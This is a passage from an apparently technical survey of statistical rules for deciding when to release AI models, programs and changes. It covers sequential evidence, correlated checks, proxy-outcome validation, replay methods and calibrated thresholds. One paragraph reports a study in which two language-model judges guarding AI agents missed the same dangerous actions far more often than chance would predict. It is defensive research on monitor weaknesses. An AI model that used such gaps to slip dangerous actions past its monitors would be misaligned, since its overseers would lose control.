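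A rule can also make no errors because it is too strict to be useful. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) compares several release rules on the same 2,000 simulated outcomes in each condition. One of them, Robust-95, made no errors because it released nothing. The study's preferred gate did release candidates. Compared with a looser gate, its error rate was 3.9 percentage points lower when the options were nearly tied, and it promoted 0.65 points fewer of the eligible candidates.

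Some evidence from real data suggests that declining to decide can help. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) tests rules that use offline scores to predict whether a change to a conversational AI system will raise or lower engagement. A rule that always made a prediction got the direction wrong 18 times. Letting it abstain in uncertain cases, with the same offline score, cut these mistakes to 8 and raised its F1 score, which penalizes both wrong predictions and missed effects, from 71.5 to 75.8 percent. A composite rule made 2 such mistakes and reached an F1 score of 82.9 percent, so better use of the evidence helped more than abstaining alone.

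### Testing until the evidence is strong enough

A gate can keep testing until the evidence is strong enough, instead of deciding after a fixed number of tests. But each extra test gives an unacceptable candidate another chance to pass by luck. If such a candidate has a 5 percent chance of passing each test, it has about a 40 percent chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests.

*When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (Cho and Sun, 2026) proposes a rule whose error limit holds however many times the evidence is checked. Cho and Sun apply it to a language model that writes a program, receives a test score and tries again, so the gate decides whether to release a single program, not whether to deploy the model. Before using the gate, the developer collects wrong programs that still scored well.

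1. **Rank the new score.** If *m* of the *n* wrong programs in the collection scored at least as well as the new program, the gate calculates (1 + *m*)/(*n* + 1). A small value means that few high-scoring failures did as well.
2. **Convert the rank into evidence.** The gate turns small values into factors above 1 and large values into factors below 1. It chooses the scale so that, if the method's assumption holds, the expected factor is at most 1 on tasks the model cannot solve.
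3. **Multiply the factors.** The evidence starts at 1, and each new attempt multiplies it by another factor.
4. **Release at a fixed level.** For a false-release limit of 10 percent, the gate releases the current program when the evidence reaches 10. For a limit of *α*, the required level is 1/*α*.

This works because, on a task the model cannot solve, the evidence behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair or unfavourable bets, without borrowing. The gambler has at most a 10 percent chance of ever reaching ten dollars, and stopping at a lucky moment doesn't improve those odds.

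Cho and Sun tested the rule on MBPP+, a set of Python programming problems, using Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small model released in 2024. The model made ten attempts at each task. The gate used the results of 30 tests per program, and the researchers checked whether each program was correct with another 70 hidden tests. The model produced at least one correct program for 148 tasks and none for the other 30.

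The table converts the reported percentages into numbers of tasks. The single-score rule uses the same ranking of scores but decides on one attempt at a time. The stability rule releases when a high score stops changing, and the confidence rule releases when the model's confidence in its output appears high.

| Rule | Correct programs released | Wrong programs released, solvable tasks | Wrong programs released, unsolvable tasks |
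|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accumulated evidence, 5% limit | 109 | 1 | 0 |
| Accumulated evidence, 10% limit | 114 | 0 | 0 |
| Accumulated evidence, 20% limit | 119 | 0 | 1 |
| Single score, 10% limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single score, 20% limit | 143 | 4 | 2 |
| Stability | 134 | 4 | 7 |
| Confidence | 102 | 14 | 23 |

The single-score rule releases nothing at a limit of 10 percent because even a perfect score is too common among wrong programs. Of the 170 wrong programs in the reference collection, 24 passed all 30 visible tests, so a perfect score gets a value of 25/171, or 14.6 percent. Accumulating evidence across scores solves this problem because each perfect score multiplies the evidence by about 1.56, so six in a row are enough to reach 10.

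At the 20 percent limit, the single-score rule releases the first program that passes all 30 visible tests, because a program that fails even one gets a value of 21.6 percent. This rule releases more correct programs and fewer wrong ones than either the stability rule or the confidence rule. The accumulated-evidence rule at the 10 percent limit releases 6 fewer wrong programs than the single-score rule, but also 29 fewer correct ones. That trade is worthwhile if releasing a wrong program is at least about five times as bad as withholding a correct one.

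The sample is too small to confirm the promised error limits. Even with zero false releases on 30 unsolvable tasks, the true rate could be as high as 9.5 percent, which is just below the 10 percent limit and well above the 5 percent limit.

The method's main assumption is also doubtful. It requires that, on an unsolvable task, the chance of a high score on the next attempt is no greater than the chance estimated from the reference collection, regardless of earlier attempts. On one task that Cho and Sun describe in detail, the model's wrong programs passed 29 of the 30 visible tests on all ten attempts. Under the assumption, the probability of ten scores that high is at most 0.216^10, or about one in 4.5 million. More likely, the model kept making the same mistake and the visible tests kept missing it.

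The evidence on that task reached 5.5 after ten attempts. The gate correctly held the program at the 10 percent limit, where the required level is 10. At the 20 percent limit, where the required level is 5, the rule's one false release came on the tenth attempt. Cho and Sun prove that the false-release rate rises only gradually when the assumption is slightly wrong. For example, if the distribution of ranks is off by at most 2 percentage points at each step, and no attempt can more than double the evidence, a 10 percent limit rises to 14.8 percent after ten attempts. A repeated error violates the assumption much more than this.

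### Requiring a candidate to pass every check

Different checks can also miss the same fault. Suppose a gate uses five checks, each of which passes 95 percent of acceptable candidates and 30 percent of unacceptable ones. If their errors are independent, a conjunctive rule, which requires a candidate to pass all five, releases 0.95^5 = 77 percent of acceptable candidates and 0.3^5 = 0.24 percent of unacceptable ones. If their errors coincide completely, the rule releases 95 percent of acceptable candidates and 30 percent of unacceptable ones, the same as a single check.

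The results for partial correlation depend on how the errors are related. In the next table, each check has an underlying normal score, and the correlation is between these scores within each group of candidates, acceptable or unacceptable. The last column assumes a base rate of 20 percent.

| Correlation | Acceptable candidates released | Unacceptable candidates released | Unacceptable share of releases |
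|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 77% | 0.24% | 0.08% |
| 0.3 | 81% | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 5.5% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 95% | 30% | 7.3% |

A correlation of 0.3 between checks makes the unacceptable share of releases ten times as high as it would be if the checks were independent. The five checks still catch far more unacceptable candidates than one check does, but a developer who multiplied the individual error rates would greatly underestimate how many get through.

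Measured correlations can be higher than this. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested gates that block dangerous actions by AI agents. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5 percent of 560 dangerous actions. They both missed the same 5.2 percent, compared with 1.1 percent if their errors had been independent. In the model used for the table, that overlap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7. When a judge was paired with fixed text-matching rules, both missed only 1.3 percent of the actions, close to the 1.4 percent expected from independent errors. These gates judge single actions and no attacker was adapting to them, but the results suggest choosing checks that work in different ways.

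Adding a check to a conjunctive rule can never cause a new false release, because any candidate that passes all the checks has also passed the earlier ones. For the same reason, it can never remove a false hold, as *Bounded Loops* (2026) proves for gates on the work of AI agents. A developer who keeps adding checks will therefore hold more and more acceptable candidates.

*The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates how large this drawback can become by working out how many checks a conjunctive rule needs to keep unacceptable candidates to at most 1 percent of releases. The checks have the same individual error rates as the five above, but there are 100 unacceptable candidates for every acceptable one.

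| Correlation | Checks needed | Acceptable candidates released |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

A developer who underestimates the correlation will also misjudge how many false releases to expect. In another of Pollanen's examples, a team applies 12 checks to 500 versions of a model, of which 10 are acceptable. The team assumes a correlation of 0.2 and expects 0.4 false releases from a conjunctive rule. If the actual correlation is 0.4, the expected number is 4.3.

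### Allowing some failures

With the same five checks and independent errors, a gate can avoid many of the false holds by requiring four passes instead of five.

| Passes required | Unacceptable candidates released | Acceptable candidates held |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 of 5 | 0.24% | 23% |
| 4 of 5 | 3.1% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 (majority) | 16% | 0.1% |

At a base rate of 20 percent, requiring four passes out of five is the best of these rules when a false release is between 1 and about 29 times as bad as a false hold. Requiring all five is better above that range, and a majority rule is better only if a false release is less bad than a false hold.

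Pollanen proves that if the correlation is the same for acceptable and unacceptable candidates, requiring more passes always lowers the unacceptable share of releases. A developer who looked only at that share would always choose the conjunctive rule, no matter how many acceptable candidates it held back. He recommends setting a limit on the share and then requiring the fewest passes that meet it.

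With many independent checks, the number a candidate must pass can be surprisingly low. In Pollanen's setting of 100 unacceptable candidates per acceptable one, requiring candidates to pass 15 of 20 checks is enough to meet the 1 percent limit, and almost every acceptable candidate passes at least 15. If the checks have a correlation of 0.3, even requiring all 20 is not enough to meet the limit.

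Letting a candidate fail some checks makes sense only when the checks are imperfect measures of the same requirement. If one check measures whether a medical system is accurate and another whether it protects patients' records, a rule requiring four passes out of five could allow the release of a system that leaks records. Pollanen therefore says mandatory requirements need separate checks that a candidate must pass.

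### Averaging scores

A majority rule counts a narrow failure the same as a complete one. A composite rule uses the size of each score, but a high score on one check can make up for a low score on another. Whether this trade-off helps depends on how unacceptable candidates score across the checks.

Suppose that the five checks produce normally distributed scores with independent errors, and that a fault lowers a check's score enough to cut the chance of passing from 95 to 30 percent. In the next table, the composite rule's threshold is set so that it holds back 23 percent of acceptable candidates, the same share as the conjunctive rule.

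| Type of unacceptable candidate | Released by conjunctive rule | Released by composite rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fault lowers all five scores | 0.24% | 0.002% |
| Fault lowers one score | 24% | 41% |

Averaging does far better when faults lower every score, because it cancels much of the noise. If a fault lowers only one score, averaging dilutes the drop with the other four scores, and the conjunctive rule does better. Neither rule does well in the second row, because only one of the five checks can detect the fault.

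This difference helps explain the results of *How often do “reasonable” scoring rules approve unsafe clinical AI?*, Walter Brown's simulation of 1,000 clinical AI tools. The conjunctive rule sets different thresholds for high-risk and standard-risk tools and permits limited overrides on three of its five checks. Brown also tested the matched and looser composite rules and a majority rule that requires at least three passes.

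About 790 of the 1,000 tools were safe. The conjunctive rule released 285 tools, all of them safe, but held back about 505 others that were also safe, or 64 percent of the safe tools.

| Rule | Tools released | Unsafe tools released | Safe tools held |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Conjunctive | 285 | 0 | 64% |
| Looser composite | about 630 | about 9 | about 21% |
| Majority | not given | about 22 | not given |

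Brown emphasizes in the summary that the conjunctive rule released no unsafe tools while the alternatives did. But the looser composite rule released about 336 more safe tools, along with about 9 unsafe ones. Preferring the conjunctive rule therefore makes sense only if releasing an unsafe clinical tool is at least 37 times as bad as holding back a safe one. That may well be true for a tool that can kill patients, but it is less obviously true for one that drafts appointment letters.

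Brown reports that the matched composite rule also released unsafe tools, but his published summary gives no rate, so it is unclear how much better the conjunctive rule does at equal strictness.

Brown also simulated unsafe tools that failed uniformly across the five domains, and the conjunctive rule's advantage over the looser composite rule collapsed. When failures were random or varied only partly between domains, the conjunctive rule released some unsafe tools, but fewer than the looser composite rule did. These results fit the calculation above, in which the conjunctive rule does best when a serious fault shows up in some domains but not others.

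One of Brown's illustrations, a case modelled on Epic's sepsis prediction tool, does little to distinguish between the rules. Hospitals have used the tool to identify patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulated tool failed all five checks, so the majority rule would also have rejected it.

The study has not been peer-reviewed, and Brown describes its parameters as illustrative. He also has an interest in the result. The simulation is part of Ethical Alpha Audit's *Research programme* (2026), which develops conjunctive rules for governing AI. Ethical Alpha Audit's *Platform Launch* advertises his audits of health AI, which use a proprietary method. His interest is another reason to want the matched figures.

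A developer can also combine the two approaches by averaging several tests of each requirement and then requiring every average to pass. With five requirements and five tests of each, the developer might set the thresholds so that an acceptable candidate has a 99 percent chance of passing each average. If the tests' errors are independent, the gate releases 95 percent of acceptable candidates and only 0.6 percent of those that fail one requirement. The conjunctive rule with one test per requirement released 77 percent of acceptable candidates and 24 percent of those that fail one requirement. The combined rule needs five times as many tests, and it improves less when their errors are correlated. If the errors of the five tests within each requirement have a correlation of 0.5, the gate releases about 30 percent of candidates that fail one requirement.

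## Where should the simulation's numbers come from, and how should a rule be chosen when they are uncertain?

The best rule can change with the base rate, the noise or the correlation between checks, so wrong inputs can make a simulation favor the wrong rule. A developer can measure some of these inputs directly. Repeating a test shows how noisy it is, and comparing a judge's verdicts with human labels shows how accurate the judge is. To learn how scores relate to real outcomes, the developer needs data on both from past releases. Other inputs, such as the harm from an accident that has never happened, have no record.

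### Predicting outcomes from scores

Developers usually validate a test by checking that its judge's ratings match people's. Schultzberg argues that a gate needs different evidence. Developers use a gate to decide whether to release a change to a product, so they have to know whether past changes that raised the score also improved the outcome for users. Schultzberg distinguishes four kinds of evidence, and only this kind supports a release decision.

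| Evidence | What it compares |
|---|---|
| The judge agrees with human graders | Individual outputs |
| A benchmark ranks models the way people do | Whole systems |
| The score accounts for a change's effect on each user | Users within one experiment |
| Changes in the score predict changes in the outcome | Releases |

Agreement between judges and humans shows only that both reward the same qualities in an output. Suppose both give higher scores to support replies that quote the refund policy in full. A change that adds these quotations will raise the score, but if customers don't read the longer replies and phone the company instead, the outcome will get worse even though the judge and the humans agreed on every reply.

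Medical statisticians have found the same problem with biomarkers. A biomarker can predict which patients will survive even when a drug's effect on the biomarker doesn't predict its effect on survival. Schultzberg proves that this can happen even if every change affects users only through the score. In his counterexample, a higher score is equally likely to help or hurt users, depending on the change, so half of all changes make the outcome worse, however much they raise the score.

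A record of past changes can show whether the relation is stable, but only for changes of the same kind. Schultzberg assumes that the past changes and the next one are independent draws from a single population, which he calls the strongest assumption in his paper. A record of prompt edits may therefore not help predict what happens when the developer switches to a new model.

### Removing noise from the record

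Schultzberg's main example is a customer-support agent with a record of 200 past changes. A judge scores replies, and the outcome is the share of customers whose problem the agent solves without a handover to a human or another contact within seven days. The developer measured this outcome for each change with an A/B test, which gives the old and new versions to randomly chosen users and compares the results.

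Both measurements are noisy. A measurement's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from true differences. The true effects on the score have a variance of 4 (in squared percentage points) and the test adds noise with a variance of 1, so the score's reliability is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The true effects on the outcome have a variance of 0.09 and the A/B tests add noise with the same variance, so the outcome's reliability is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5.

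Suppose that the true squared correlation is 0.6, so that true changes in the score account for 60 percent of the variance in true changes in the outcome. In a large record, the observed squared correlation will be about

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

A developer who took this figure at face value would conclude that the test predicts much less than it does.

To correct it, Schultzberg subtracts the noise from the variances. If the errors in the test and the A/B tests are independent, they inflate the two variances but leave the covariance unchanged on average. The developer knows roughly how large the noise is from the standard errors of past measurements. In the example the covariance is 0.465, which gives

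before correction: 0.465² / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24

after correction: 0.465² / (4 × 0.09) = 0.60.

The correction removes most of the bias, but the estimate remains uncertain. Schultzberg simulated records of 200 changes with a true squared correlation of 0.5 and reliabilities of 0.5. On average, the uncorrected estimates were 0.37 too low and the corrected ones were 0.03 too high, but individual corrected estimates still typically missed by about 0.17.

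Misjudging the noise can make the gate too strict or too lenient. In another set of simulations, when the developer understated the standard errors by 20 percent, the estimated squared correlation fell from about 0.6 to 0.34, and the gate shipped 4 percent of changes instead of 15 percent.

The more dangerous mistake is to measure the score and the outcome on the same user sessions, because a lucky sample then raises both. When the errors in the two measurements had a correlation of 0.5, the estimate rose to 0.98, and 11.6 percent of releases were unacceptable, above the intended limit of 10 percent.

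A record can also be misleading if it includes only changes that passed an earlier screen. The remaining variation in scores can then be smaller than the noise that the correction subtracts. In one of Schultzberg's examples, the estimated squared correlation is 1 when the true value is 0.6.

### Ship, test or kill

Schultzberg's gate can ship a change, kill it, or send it to an A/B test. In the terms used so far, these are a release, a hold and a referral. His formula uses the following quantities, all in percentage points or their squares except *α* and *z*.

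| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---:|
| *x* | Measured change in the new version's score | varies |
| *μ*_score | Mean true change in the score across past changes | 0.5 |
| *μ*_outcome | Mean true change in the outcome | 0.05 |
| *V*_score | Variance of true changes in the score | 4 |
| *V*_outcome | Variance of true changes in the outcome | 0.09 |
| *c* | Covariance of the true changes | 0.465 |
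| *σ*² | Variance of the noise in *x* | 1 |
| *α* | Highest acceptable risk of a wrong decision | 10% |
| *z* | Value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability *α* | 1.28 |

Let *A* = *V*_score + *σ*² = 5 be the variance of measured score changes. If all the distributions are normal, the best prediction of the change in the outcome is

*μ*_outcome + (*c*/*A*) × (*x* − *μ*_score).

Each additional point on the score adds only 0.465/5 = 0.093 points to the predicted outcome. The variance of the uncertainty around the prediction is

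*v* = *V*_outcome − *c*²/*A* = 0.09 − 0.043 = 0.047,

so its standard deviation, √*v*, is 0.216. The risk that the change fails to improve the outcome is at most 10 percent if the predicted improvement is at least 1.28 × 0.216 = 0.277 points. Solving for *x* gives the rule

ship when *x* ≥ *μ*_score + (*z*√*v* − *μ*_outcome) × *A*/*c* = 0.5 + (0.277 − 0.05) × 10.76 = 2.94.

By the same reasoning, the gate kills a change if the chance that it would improve the outcome is at most 10 percent:

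kill when *x* ≤ *μ*_score + (−*z*√*v* − *μ*_outcome) × *A*/*c* = 0.5 + (−0.277 − 0.05) × 10.76 = −3.02.

Every change with a score between −3.02 and +2.94 points goes to an A/B test. In the example, the gate ships 14 percent of changes, kills 6 percent and tests the other 80 percent. The 10 percent limit applies to each change, including one exactly at the threshold. Most shipped changes score above the threshold, so only 4.9 percent of them fail to improve the outcome.

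If the developer fitted a straight line to the uncorrected record and treated all the scatter around it as real, the shipping threshold would be 5.06 points, and only 2 percent of changes would ship.

The share of changes that the gate can decide without an A/B test depends heavily on how well the score predicts the outcome.

| True squared correlation | Ship at or above | Shipped | Killed | Sent to an A/B test |
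|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 points | 14% | 6% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 points | 27% | 16% | 57% |

Even an excellent test leaves more than half of the changes undecided, partly because most have small effects. An analyst can simulate changes using the same means, variances and covariance, then compare this gate with others.

### The cost of estimating the inputs

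These thresholds assume that the developer knows the inputs exactly. To see the effect of estimating them instead, Schultzberg simulated 1,000 records at each of three sizes, with a true squared correlation of 0.6 and a risk limit of 5 percent. He set a threshold from each record and calculated what share of the changes shipped under it would fail to improve the outcome.

| Past changes in the record | Average unacceptable share of releases | Records that gave a gate above the 5% limit |
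|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 3.3% | 20% |
| 200 | 3.0% | 13% |
| 400 | 2.7% | 6% |

If the inputs were known, 2.5 percent of the gate's releases would be bad changes. A gate that exceeds the limit therefore has at least twice that share. For the worst record, the share was 16.8 percent. A developer has only one record and cannot tell from it whether the estimates are lucky or unlucky.

One remedy is to set the threshold for a stricter limit than the developer needs, though this means shipping fewer changes. With known inputs, lowering the limit from 10 to 5 percent raises the threshold from 2.94 to 3.79 points and cuts the share of changes shipped from 14 to 7 percent.

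### Pooling unlike changes

If a team has too few comparable changes and combines different kinds, it can create a correlation between score and outcome that exists within none of them. Suppose that small changes lower both the score and the outcome by 3 points on average, while large changes raise both by 3 points. Within each kind, the true effects on the score and the outcome are independent, each with a variance of 1, so their squared correlation is zero. In an equal mixture, the covariance is 9 and each variance is 10, so the squared correlation is 9²/(10 × 10) = 0.81. The team could use the score to tell large changes from small ones, but not to choose between two changes of the same kind.

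Schultzberg also simulated a more realistic case, with one group of changes modelled on prompt edits and another on model switches. The squared correlation was 0.72 for the prompt edits, 0.02 for the model switches and 0.27 in the pooled record. He then used the pooled record to set a gate with a 5 percent limit and applied it to the model switches. The gate shipped 9.8 percent of them, and 10.6 percent of the shipped changes failed to improve the outcome. A gate fitted to the model switches alone would have required a gain of 13.5 points and sent every change to an A/B test.

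Comparisons between very different models carry the same risk. In Bodhwani and colleagues' experiments, a judge ranked 25 varied agents almost perfectly but often chose the worse of two similar ones. Schultzberg recommends that teams define the kinds of change before they estimate anything, then check whether the slope relating score to outcome is the same for each kind.

That check works only for differences the team has thought to look for. A hidden group of changes can make a gate dangerous even when the team estimates the overall correlation correctly. In another simulation, one change in five came from a hidden group whose scores were only weakly related to outcomes. The estimated squared correlation was close to the true value for the mixture, but 26 percent of shipped changes failed to improve the outcome, against a limit of 10 percent.

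### A trial on headlines

Schultzberg tried his method on public data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on randomly chosen readers. After exclusions, he had 183 headline changes, each from a separate experiment. The language model GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get. The outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

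The reliabilities were high, at 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks, so noise could not have hidden a strong relation. The corrected squared correlation was only 0.023. At a 10 percent risk limit, the fitted threshold was a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale. No change could gain that much, so the gate shipped nothing and sent every change to an A/B test.

This is a weak test of whether scores can predict outcomes, because the judge rated clarity while the outcome was clicks. Schultzberg chose the mismatch to show that a precise score can still be a poor predictor. The result shows that the gate can block changes when the score is useless, but it doesn't test the gate's error limit, because no changes shipped. The 183 changes were also split among ten classes of only 9 to 27 each, too few to tell whether clarity predicted clicks for some kinds of headline.

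### Replaying rules on past experiments

A developer can avoid modelling the relation between scores and outcomes by applying each rule to past experiments and adding up the gains it would have produced. Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) did this with 123 A/B tests at Netflix in *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*. Netflix gave each version to some users during its test, so the records include outcomes for versions it never launched.

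The simplest replay exaggerates the gains. Suppose that 100 changes have no effect on users, that each A/B test measures the effect with a standard error of 1 point, and that a rule launches every change that measured above zero. Adding up the measured effects of the launched changes gives an apparent gain of about 40 points, although the true gain is zero, because the launched changes are the ones whose measurement errors happened to be positive. This bias is called the winner's curse. Adding more experiments makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reduce the bias.

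Chou and colleagues avoid the curse by choosing and measuring on different users:

1. **Split the users.** Divide the users in each experiment randomly into groups, for example ten.
2. **Choose a version.** Apply the rule to nine of the groups.
3. **Measure the choice.** Estimate the effect of the chosen version on the remaining group.
4. **Repeat and average.** Let each group take its turn as the one left out, then average the results over all groups and experiments.

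The estimate is usually slightly too low, because the rule has less data in the replay than it would have in practice. Using more groups reduces this problem.

The method matters most when a rule relies on a proxy score measured on the same users as the outcome. People who click more may be more likely to keep their subscriptions, so a random surplus of active users in one version will raise both measures. A simple replay would then make a click-based rule appear to improve retention, even if the changes it selected were only clickbait.

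Chou and colleagues compared Netflix's existing rule, which required a statistically significant gain in an established proxy score, with two rules based on a new proxy. One of the new rules looked far better than the other under the simple replay, but the two were about equally good when separate users were used for choosing and measuring. Netflix adopted the rule the researchers recommended, which they estimated would have increased the gains in its main outcome by about 33 percent.

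The evidence for the 33 percent gain is suggestive. The p-values were between 0.07 and 0.09, so a difference this large would not be very surprising if the rules were equally good. The researchers also tried other combinations of rules that they do not report, and they mention no adjustment for this. They accepted weaker evidence because the possible gains were large and the new rule was easy to adopt. This is reasonable when choosing between two launch rules for a streaming service, but less so where a mistake could cause serious harm.

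Replay can also compare thresholds on an offline test if the developer kept the old scores. If the test used separate data, the winner's curse does not affect a threshold fixed in advance, but it does affect the best of many thresholds tried on the same record. The method also assumes that the effect of one change does not depend on which others the company launched, and it cannot cover a candidate too dangerous to give to any users.

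### Certifying a threshold with labelled cases

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. The developer sets an error limit *α* and a small probability *δ*, and the method selects a threshold whose error rate has at most probability *δ* of exceeding *α*. It makes no assumption about how scores relate to the truth, but it requires labelled cases drawn independently from the same population as future cases.

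1. **List the thresholds.** Do this before looking at the labels.
2. **Test each threshold.** Suppose that its true error rate is above *α*, and calculate a p-value, which limits the probability of seeing as few errors as the labelled cases contain.
3. **Allow for the number of tests.** In the simplest version, a threshold passes if its p-value is at most *δ* divided by the number of thresholds.
4. **Choose among those that pass.** The developer may take whichever releases the most, because the guarantee covers all of them at once. If none pass, the gate releases nothing.

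Suppose a developer wants to be 90 percent confident that at most 5 percent of releases are unacceptable. If a single threshold makes no errors among *n* labelled releases, the p-value is 0.95^*n*, which falls below 0.10 at 45 releases. With ten thresholds to test, each p-value must be below 0.01, which takes 90 releases without an error.

The developer can avoid correcting for multiple tests by testing the thresholds in a fixed order, usually from strictest to most lenient, and stopping at the first failure. To approve any bad threshold, the developer would first have to approve the earliest bad one, and the probability of that is at most *δ*.

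*Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) applies a similar method to the release of individual answers. One language model answers a question, and another scores the answer and gives feedback for the next attempt. The gate releases the first answer whose score reaches the threshold within a set number of attempts, and otherwise passes the question to a human expert. Experts label answers from a pilot run. The method then approves combinations of threshold and attempt limit, and selects the approved combination that releases the most answers.

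Cho and Sun tested the method on questions about financial reports, with thresholds of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 and up to ten attempts. They required 90 percent confidence that at most 5 percent of released answers would be wrong. For comparison, they tested rules that release an answer after several high scores in a row. The table gives results on 1,000 separate questions, and the calibrated rows are averages over 30 pilot samples.

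| Method | Labelled answers | Questions released | Errors among releases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Calibrated | 1,000 | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Calibrated | 3,000 | 17.5% | 1.2% |
| Calibrated | 5,000 | 24.2% | 1.2% |
| Three scores of at least 0.90 in a row | 0 | 86.9% | 8.2% |
| Five scores of at least 0.95 in a row | 0 | 76.9% | 5.7% |
| Three scores of 1.00 in a row | 0 | 1.3% | 0% |

The labels provided evidence that a rule met the limit, but they did not make the scores more accurate. With 5,000 labels, 29 of the 30 pilot samples led to the same simple rule, which releases the first answer to score 1.00 within ten attempts. With 1,000 labels, the method approved that rule in only three samples and released nothing in the other 27. A developer who guessed this rule at the start would have released as many answers, but without evidence that it met the limit.

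Much of the labelling went to testing unpromising thresholds. The pilot assigned each question to one of the three thresholds at random, and many more answers passed the two lower ones. The results on the separate questions suggest that fewer than one label in seven was for the threshold of 1.00. If the developer had committed to the eventual rule in advance, 105 labelled releases with at most two errors would have been enough to certify it. At an error rate of 1.2 percent, a sample of that size would have at most two errors about 87 percent of the time.

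The number of labels needed also depends on how far the true error rate is below the limit. In a simulation with a 10 percent limit, Cho and Sun needed 600 labels when the error rate was 5 percentage points below it, and 16,300 when it was 1 point below. They prove that no method can avoid this kind of growth, in which halving the distance to the limit roughly quadruples the number of labels. On a set of harder financial questions, the method approved nothing at the 5 percent limit even with 800 labels, although the strictest rule had an error rate of about 1.5 percent.

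Real experts might make the task harder still. The labels in this study came from the benchmark's answers. Cho and Sun checked those answers against the original reports with help from an AI tool, and they excluded 377 questions without a reliable answer. An organization could not exclude such questions in practice.

These guarantees suit a gate that makes thousands of similar decisions. A gate that releases whole systems would need at least 45 comparable past systems with known outcomes, all acceptable, to certify the 5 percent limit. A company that releases a few major models a year will change its methods before it has such a record.

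### Choosing a rule without a record

When no record supplies an input, the analyst can run a scenario sweep, which tests every rule under each plausible value of that input, or under combinations of values if several inputs are uncertain. If one rule does best in every scenario, the developer can choose it without knowing which scenario is true. Usually different rules do best in different scenarios, and the developer needs a way to choose between them.

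In the normal-score example, suppose a false release is nine times as bad as a false hold, but the developer does not know whether the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 or 1. The next table gives the weighted error total per 1,000 candidates, counting each false hold as 1 and each false release as 9.

| Threshold | Cost if noise is 0.5 | Cost if noise is 1 | Worst cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
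| 0.72 | 305 | 663 | 663 |
| 1.19 | 362 | 500 | 500 |
| 1.81 | 448 | 450 | 450 |
| None released | 500 | 500 | 500 |

A worst-case rule chooses the threshold whose worst-case cost is lowest, at 1.81. This protects the developer if the test is noisy but wastes much of the benefit if the test is accurate.

Minimax regret compares each threshold with the best one for the same scenario. The regret is the difference between their losses. For example, if the noise is 0.5, a threshold of 1.81 gives a loss of 448 and the best threshold gives a loss of 305, so the regret is 143.

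| Threshold | Regret if noise is 0.5 | Regret if noise is 1 | Largest regret |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.72 | 0 | 213 | 213 |
| 1.19 | 57 | 50 | 57 |
| 1.81 | 143 | 0 | 143 |
| None released | 195 | 50 | 195 |

A threshold of 1.19 has the smallest maximum regret. It is never far from the best choice, though it is not the best in either scenario.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses minimax regret (Savage, 1951; Manski, 2004) to choose how an AI company should divide its computing power before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. Among the simple fixed rules Gan tested, committing early had little downside unless safety research also made the models more capable.

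The results of both methods depend on which scenarios the analyst includes. Suppose the analyst adds a third scenario in which the noise has a standard deviation of 2. A threshold of 1.81 would then give a loss of 817, compared with 500 for releasing nothing, so an analyst using either method would choose to release nothing. The new scenario has this effect even if it is very unlikely, because neither method uses probabilities. An analyst who wants a strict gate can get one by adding a bad enough scenario, so readers need to know why each scenario is plausible.

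Rough probabilities can therefore help a developer who can say what range a probability falls in but cannot defend an exact figure. With only the original two scenarios, 1.19 is the best of the four options if the probability of the higher noise level is between 26 and 63 percent. Below that range, 0.72 is better, and above it, 1.81 is.

### When to release self-driving cars

In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves used a scenario sweep to study when regulators should allow self-driving cars on the road. Their RAND study, *The Enemy of Good*, compared allowing sales once the cars were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Nobody knew how quickly the cars would spread or improve, so Kalra and Groves compared the policies in many simulated futures. The inputs included how widely people would adopt the cars, how the cars would affect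 demand for travel, how safe they would be at first and later, and whether owners could upgrade them (Kalra and Groves, 2017, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*).

Waiting did not save lives in the long term under any of the conditions that Kalra and Groves explored. At best, it led to about as many deaths as early release, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths. In the short term, early release saved more lives in "nearly all conditions", according to a passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, which gives the short term as 15 years and the long term as 30. Since early release was never worse in the long term, a regulator concerned only with long-term deaths, and satisfied that the study had covered the plausible futures, would not have needed to calculate regret.

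However, the study compared standards for true safety, not thresholds on a test. Its policies release cars when they are actually 10 percent safer. *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017), a RAND news release, itself cites earlier research that found proving safety on the road before deployment would take decades or longer.

To have an even chance of demonstrating a 10 percent improvement over human drivers at the 5 percent significance level, a test fleet would have to drive roughly the distance over which human drivers cause 270 deaths. The United States had just over 35,000 road deaths in 2015, so that distance is about 1/130 of what Americans drive in a year. A regulator would have to rely on weaker evidence and would sometimes admit cars more dangerous than human drivers. To compare real gates, the simulation would need to include those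 false releases.

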